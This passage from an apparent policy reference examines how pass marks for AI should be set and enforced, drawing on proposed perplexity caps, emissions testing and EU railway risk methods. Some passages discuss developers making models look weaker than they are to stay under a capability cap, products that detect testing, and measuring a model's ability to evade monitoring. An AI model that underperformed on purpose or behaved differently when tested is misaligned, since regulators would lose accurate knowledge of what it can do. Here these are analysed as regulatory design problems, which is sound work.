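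*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later the company's leaders suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

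A cap on capability reverses the usual direction of gaming. The provider of a skin cancer app that has to score above a minimum wants the app to look good, but a developer that has to stay under a cap to continue its work has a reason to make its model look worse.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the objections:

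1. The measure misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's general capability scale, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
2. A developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
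3. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions.

The first objection has good evidence behind it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. The objection about gaming is still a prediction, since no limit exists to game, but the formula shows why it is plausible. If a model with a perplexity of 8 starts giving one word in every hundred a probability of one in a million, and predicts the rest as well as before, its perplexity rises to about 9. The model is just as capable if those words don't matter for useful work.

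*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training methods and data and try to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Some cases may have no clear answer, such as when a company changes how it divides text into tokens and this worsens its score.

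Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the limit. They expect others to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard, and they point out that a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan also wants to keep the measure, but alongside measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Both sides therefore accept that perplexity is useful, but they differ on how much a limit based mainly on it would achieve.

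### Which remedies work

There is fairly good evidence that hidden test sets work, at least against tuning. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, shows teams their scores on one part of the test data while they work, then ranks them on another part whose scores they have not seen. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across more than 100 competitions and found little sign that teams had tuned their models to the first part.

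Even a public benchmark can remain more reliable than Goodhart's law suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that did better on the old ones generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder, rather than to years of tuning models to the old ones.

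Rotating the questions helps when a hidden set leaks or a model memorises it. China updates its question banks monthly. In medicine, rotation would be expensive. The German SCREEN project examined about 360,000 people and found 585 melanomas, so finding 1,000 new melanomas by screening would mean examining about 600,000 people. If one year's cases were harder, the same pass mark would also become stricter. Neither hiding nor rotating the questions helps much against a model that recognises the style of a test.

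The evidence for requiring several metrics is weaker. This requirement blocks simple trade-offs, such as raising sensitivity by flagging every photograph, but only if the product has to pass every metric. If the provider can choose which metrics to report, each extra one is another chance to find a flattering result. Diesel cars had to meet separate limits for carbon monoxide, particles and nitrogen oxides in the same laboratory test, yet many still exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road.

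Independent testing of products in use has the strongest record. It exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and the road test that followed reduced real emissions. It also caught inaccurate blood glucose meters. It works against tuning and products that detect when they are being tested, provided the tester buys the product as a customer would and uses it in ordinary conditions. When AI runs on the provider's own computers, the provider may be able to identify the tester's account, so the tester needs an account that looks like any other customer's. For recruitment software, the tester also needs a way to tell which applicants were suitable.

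Reporting how far a product exceeds the threshold is meant to give companies a reason to keep improving after they pass. If buyers could see scores of 91% and 97% instead of two identical certificates, the better app might sell more. The clustering of car models makes this plausible, because it shows manufacturers responding to small differences in tax and on labels. But that clustering occurs at cut-offs, so it doesn't show that companies would work as hard for a gradual reward. Publishing the margin also gives companies a new reason to inflate their results, so it requires a test they can't easily influence.

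### Whether a gamed minimum is better than none

Defenders of numeric thresholds can accept most of this and reply that an imperfect minimum still improves products. The car figures partly support this. Diesel emissions on the road fell by about 40% between Euro 3 and Euro 6, and real fuel consumption also improved, even though both official figures exaggerated the progress. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without limits, and the data can't show how much. The limit also gave researchers something to compare their measurements with and gave authorities a legal basis for acting against Volkswagen.

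The reply is weaker when other people rely on the number. London's Ultra Low Emission Zone exempts Euro 6 diesel cars from its daily charge, including early models that emitted several times the limit on the road. The mayor's office relied on an existing standard, as a hospital might rely on a CE mark when it buys software. For AI, the presumption of conformity adds to this effect because it puts the burden of proof on an authority that doubts the product.

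Suppose the skin cancer app that scored 95% in the test finds 85% of melanomas in use, and the pass mark has kept out a worse app that finds 70%. Someone who would have used the worse app is better off. But if dermatologists find 88%, someone who trusts the certificate and cancels a dermatology appointment is worse off than if the app had never gone on sale.

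## Ways to divide the task between several bodies

A committee that designs a hard-to-game test for skin cancer apps doesn't also have to decide how many melanomas the apps may miss. Setting a pass mark involves at least seven tasks, and different bodies can take them on:

| Part | Question for the skin cancer app |
|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | How many users may have a melanoma that nobody catches in time? |
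| Metric | Should the test measure sensitivity, specificity or both? |
| Test method and data | Which patients, how many of them, and what counts as the correct diagnosis? |
| Minimum value | What result must every app of this kind reach? |
| Stricter value for one product | Must this app do better, because its maker easily could? |
| Check | Who verifies the result? |
| Revision | Who changes the number, and when? |

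It helps to separate the tolerable harm, such as 1 untreated melanoma per 2,000 users, from the minimum performance derived from it, such as 95% sensitivity. If a body publishes only the 95%, nobody can work out how to adjust the figure when the user population changes.

Bisconti, Galisai, Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards that would separate general methods from the details of each field. A 2009 arrangement for the EU's railways goes further.

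### Three ways to accept a risk on the railways

A company that had proved a train control system safe in one member state often had to prove it again in the next. The European Commission described these repeat assessments in the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009) and wrote that the lack of a common approach was an obstacle to opening the railway market. The regulation created a common safety method, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) later replaced with a revised version.

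The method applies when someone changes the railway, for example by installing new signals. The company behind the change, called the proposer, may be a train operator, a track manager, a maintenance firm or a manufacturer. It first decides whether the change is significant, considering among other things how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether the company could reverse it. For a significant change, the proposer lists the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable in one of three ways:

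1. **Codes of practice.** The proposer follows written rules that the railway sector widely recognises and that deal with the hazard in question. The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis.
2. **Comparison with a reference system.** The proposer shows that the new system is at least as safe as an existing one. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and must still qualify for approval in the country concerned. It must also have similar functions and work in similar conditions.
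3. **Explicit risk estimation.** The proposer estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with criteria based on EU law or national rules. The European Commission notes that companies frequently do this for complex or innovative changes.

The proposer chooses the route, and the independent assessor cannot impose a different one. Only explicit risk estimation can require a numeric limit, and even then the proposer may argue qualitatively. A company that replaces a signal with a nearly identical model therefore doesn't need to calculate anything.

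An AI provider could similarly follow a detailed standard, show that its app does at least as well as dermatologists in the same clinic, or calculate the harm directly. For skin cancer apps, the comparison with dermatologists is probably the most practical at the moment, because no detailed standard exists and nobody has set the limit on harm that the direct calculation needs.

### The design targets and their limits

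For explicit risk estimation, the method includes two harmonised design targets, which are maximum failure rates for a function of a technical system. The last column gives an example for a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Most credible result of the failure | Maximum failure rate | Failures in the fleet at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| An accident that typically affects many people and kills several | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour | 1 in 200 years |
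| An accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour | 1 in 2 years |

The 2009 method contained only the stricter figure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added the second, which was delayed because the European Commission had to check that railways would remain at least as safe as before. The regulation also dropped the term "risk acceptance criteria" for the figures, to make clear that they apply to technical systems and not to the railway as a whole.

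A proposer that meets the applicable target and its conditions doesn't have to reduce the risk further. The AI Act sets no such limit on providers' duty, because Article 9 requires them to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible.

The targets apply in full only if the failure can cause the accident without anything else going wrong. If a separate alarm catches 99 of every 100 failures of a braking function, the function could fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour while accidents stayed at 10⁻⁹. The proposer may use the looser figure if it can demonstrate that accidents would stay at that rate. For a skin cancer tool, a dermatologist who re-examines the mole serves the same purpose as the alarm.

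As with machinery and aviation, the figures themselves would be of little use for AI. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017), published by the EU's rail agency, ERA, explains that a calculation against the target covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out. Engineers can't quantify systematic failures, so they have to control them through safety and quality processes. The regulation defines a systematic failure as one that "occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs", and this definition fits an image classifier that keeps missing melanomas on dark skin. Only tests on patients can show how often the classifier misses them.

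### How a common figure made approvals portable

Under the railway method, once a system has been accepted on the basis of an assessor's report, no other assessor may challenge that report. This applies only if the new railway uses the system under the same conditions and the first approval used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. Before the EU had common criteria, an authority could reject a foreign approval on the grounds that its own criteria were stricter.

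The design targets removed that reason for refusal, because they are "the most demanding design targets that can be required for mutual recognition". If a manufacturer has shown in Austria that its system meets 10⁻⁹, the Portuguese authority can't normally require 10⁻¹⁰. It can still ask whether Portuguese tracks present different hazards. Jovicic describes mutual recognition as the main purpose of the targets, which are voluntary and correspond to existing levels of railway safety.

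Both sides can depart from the figures for a stated reason. A member state may require a stricter target through a formally notified national rule if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer may use a looser target for a particular hazard if it can show that doing so will maintain the existing level of safety.

The work is therefore spread across several bodies:

| Part | Who holds it on the railways |
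|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | EU legislators, who require member states to maintain railway safety and improve it where reasonably practicable |
| Metric and minimum value | The Commission, on ERA's recommendation and after a committee of member states gives its opinion |
| Test method and data | Mainly the standards bodies |
| Different value for one product | A member state (stricter) or the proposer (looser), each with reasons |
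| Check | An independent assessor, with a national authority supervising companies |
| Revision | ERA collects experience and recommends changes, and the Commission decides |

Certificates from notified bodies under the AI Act are already valid throughout the EU, so AI providers don't face quite the same problem at borders. For them, a common threshold would mainly make decisions more consistent between notified bodies.

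### Where the railway method has struggled

The method has been less successful at getting companies and assessors to use it properly. In *Regulation 402/2013 on the CSM for risk assessment and independent safety assessment* (2020), Jovicic reports that many companies misuse the idea of a significant change to avoid the full procedure and the independent assessor. They can do this because the proposer of a change decides whether it is significant. AI providers have a similar opportunity when they describe their product's intended purpose.

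Assessors also disagree about what their job is. According to ERA's *Recommendation for Use 01*, some believe they must judge whether the results are suitable, while others think they only need to check that the company carried out the steps. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) records a complaint from CER, an association of railway companies, that assessors often report whether a company applied the method correctly without saying enough about the results. CER suspects that some assessors want to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

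This is a warning for AI, because railway assessors have official figures and many years of experience, and a notified body that assesses a skin cancer app without an official figure has even more reason to check only the paperwork.

### Default values with published reasons

A regulator could set a default pass mark and let providers depart from it if they publish their reasons. This differs from a harmonised standard, where the reasons for a departure normally stay in the technical documentation. It also differs from the figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for driverless vehicles, which manufacturers can replace without telling the public why.

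Suppose the default for home skin cancer apps is 95% sensitivity, based on the limit of 1 untreated melanoma per 2,000 users, and 1% of users have melanoma. A company wants to use 92%. It publishes a study showing that its reminders to see a doctor lead to timely treatment for 40% of the people whose melanoma the app misses. The share of misses that nobody else catches is then 60%, and the required sensitivity is:

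1 − (1/2,000) / (0.01 × 0.6) ≈ 91.7%

Anyone can check this argument. A dermatologist might dispute the 40%, and a competitor might copy the reminders. But if the company wrote only that 92% was "appropriate for the intended purpose", the public would not learn why.

Experience from company law suggests that many explanations would be of this second kind. Companies listed in London have long had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. Shareholders can respond to a bad explanation by selling their shares, but rejected job applicants have no comparable option. A default for AI would therefore need an authority that can reject explanations, and a rule that the default applies when an explanation is rejected.

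### Licensed private regulators

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical division called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator that doesn't achieve the outcomes.

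One proposal would have elected politicians decide how much harm is tolerable, and specialists choose the metrics, tests and minimum values. Notified bodies have a narrower role, because they check products against rules that others have written. The danger is that companies will choose lenient regulators, so the proposal depends on the government noticing when a regulator has become too lenient.

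That takes a lot of data, even for a harm that people can count. Under the same limit of 1 untreated melanoma per 2,000 users, the government would expect 2 cases from a regulator at the limit whose apps have 4,000 users. If it investigated at 5 or more cases, it would wrongly investigate that regulator about 5% of the time, but would miss one whose apps caused twice the permitted harm about 63% of the time. With 40,000 users and an investigation at 28 cases, it would catch almost every regulator whose apps caused twice the permitted harm. For recruitment software, nobody counts the wrongful rejections, so the government could not enforce a limit on them.

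SB 813, a 2025 California bill, resembled this model. The state would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI systems. In the bill's original form, certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy oversight. The bill did not become law in 2025.

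### Thresholds that tighten as data arrive

When nobody knows the right figure, a regulator can set a provisional one and state in advance how new data will change it. Suppose the regulator keeps the limit of 1 in 2,000 for a new kind of app and assumes that doctors will catch half of the melanomas it misses. The required sensitivity is then 90%. Two years later, cancer registries show that doctors catch only 20%, because patients trust the false all-clear and stay at home. The regulator can then use the same formula to raise the threshold to 93.75%, without another political decision about how much harm to tolerate.

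If a company's own incident reports could raise its threshold, honest companies would get stricter thresholds than companies that kept quiet. It would be better to apply any new threshold to every app of the same kind and to base it on data from registries or random checks. Missed melanomas may take years to come to light, so an early lack of incidents wouldn't justify a looser threshold.

Comparable incident data is slow to collect. ERA has developed another method that would give railway companies a common way to classify and report safety events. *Sector stakeholder view on the forthcoming adoption of the CSM ASLP* (2025), a letter from eleven rail associations, shows that the method was still awaiting adoption in December 2025.

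The EU's provisional road limit for diesel emissions was looser at first and tightened on a fixed date, whatever the measurements showed. It also led to a dispute over who could set it. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed with Paris, Brussels and Madrid that the Commission had no power to relax a limit that legislators had set. The Court of Justice overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case, which left open whether the Commission had that power. A law on provisional AI thresholds should specify who may loosen a figure as well as who may tighten it.

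### Who could do what for two AI systems

The two allocations below are this reference's own analysis. They assign work to the body that seems best placed to do it under current EU law, which isn't always the body that does it now.

For the skin cancer detector:

| Part | Best-placed body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | The Commission, through common specifications under medical device law, with advice from patients and dermatologists | A decision to use this power for skin cancer software |
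| Metric | JTC 21 | A finished accuracy standard |
| Test method and data | Standards bodies working with dermatologists | A large official set of biopsy-confirmed cases that providers haven't seen |
| Minimum value | The Commission, with separate values for home and professional use | Reliable estimates of how many missed melanomas doctors catch |
| Stricter value for one product | The provider, which must reduce risk further where it can | A firm duty to give evidence for its criteria |
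| Check | A notified body, then national authorities after sale | Routine tests of apps bought as a customer would buy them |
| Revision | The Commission and national device authorities | A review date and a link to cancer registries |

The Commission is a better choice than JTC 21 to set the level of tolerable harm because it answers, if indirectly, to elected politicians. Medical device law already gives it the power it used for HIV tests, so it wouldn't have to wait until the conditions in Article 41 of the AI Act are met. The resulting figure would be a device requirement, so it wouldn't automatically settle what counts as "appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act. But the same notified body assesses compliance with both laws, and it would have trouble accepting a lower figure under one than under the other.

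For a tool that ranks job applicants:

| Part | Best-placed body | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | The European Parliament and the Council | Any decision on how many suitable applicants a tool may reject |
| Metric | JTC 21 for errors with a definite answer; legislators and courts for the choice between measures of fairness | An accepted measure of who is suitable |
| Test method and data | JTC 21, with unions and equality bodies | Data on what became of rejected applicants |
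| Minimum value | The Commission, for errors with a definite answer only | A standard or common specification that covers them |
| Stricter value | Member states and collective agreements, for employers' use of the tool | Certainty that the relevant rule protects applicants |
| Check | A market surveillance authority | An outside check before sale |
| Revision | The Commission | Incident data and a review date |

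No one yet has a good way to set a minimum standard for a CV-ranking tool's overall ranking, but a tester can check for simpler mistakes. A tool may miss a nursing licence that the CV clearly states, or rank the same CV differently in another file format. If a tester put known qualifications into 3,000 varied CVs and the tool read all of them correctly, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A tool could pass this test and still rank applicants badly, so it would also need a staged release.

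The stricter value could come from Article 2 of the AI Act, which lets member states have laws, or allow collective agreements, that protect workers better when employers use AI. A country could therefore require employers to have a person review every rejection, even though it couldn't freely set a higher pass mark for selling the tool. However, the provision refers to workers, and a person applying for a first job may not be one.

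### When each body assumes another has set the number

Dividing the task creates a new risk that nobody will decide what result is acceptable. The provider in the earlier example follows a standard without a pass mark, arrives at 85%, and assumes that the standard makes this result acceptable. The notified body confirms that the provider followed the standard, and the market surveillance authority presumes conformity. All three have done their part without anyone deciding whether an app may miss 15 of every 100 melanomas. Bisconti and Galisai's warning about gaps between authorities applies here to the most important decision.

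Railways divide responsibility for hazards through a hazard record. The European Commission requires the proposer to list every hazard in it, along with the safety measures, the route to acceptance and the organisation responsible for controlling the hazard. If one company assigns a hazard to another, the hazard counts as controlled only when the second company has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. If they can't agree, the proposer must find a solution. The proposer must finally declare in writing that all the identified risks are under control.

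An AI provider could keep a similar record for its acceptance threshold, with a line for each of the seven parts. Each line would give the decision, its date, the body that made it and a reference to the published text. If no public or standards body had set the minimum value, the provider would have to state that it had set the figure itself. If Annex Z also left such a figure open to challenge, the assessor would know that it had to make its own judgement of the 85%.

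This might not need a new law. The Commission can amend Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, to keep up with technical progress, and it could arguably use that power to add the record. But somebody would still have to fill any gap the record revealed. For the skin cancer app, a notified body can refuse the certificate until the provider justifies its threshold. No outsider reads the documentation for recruitment software before sale, so its record would have to be in the Act's public database, where applicants, unions and competitors could see that the provider had set its own threshold.
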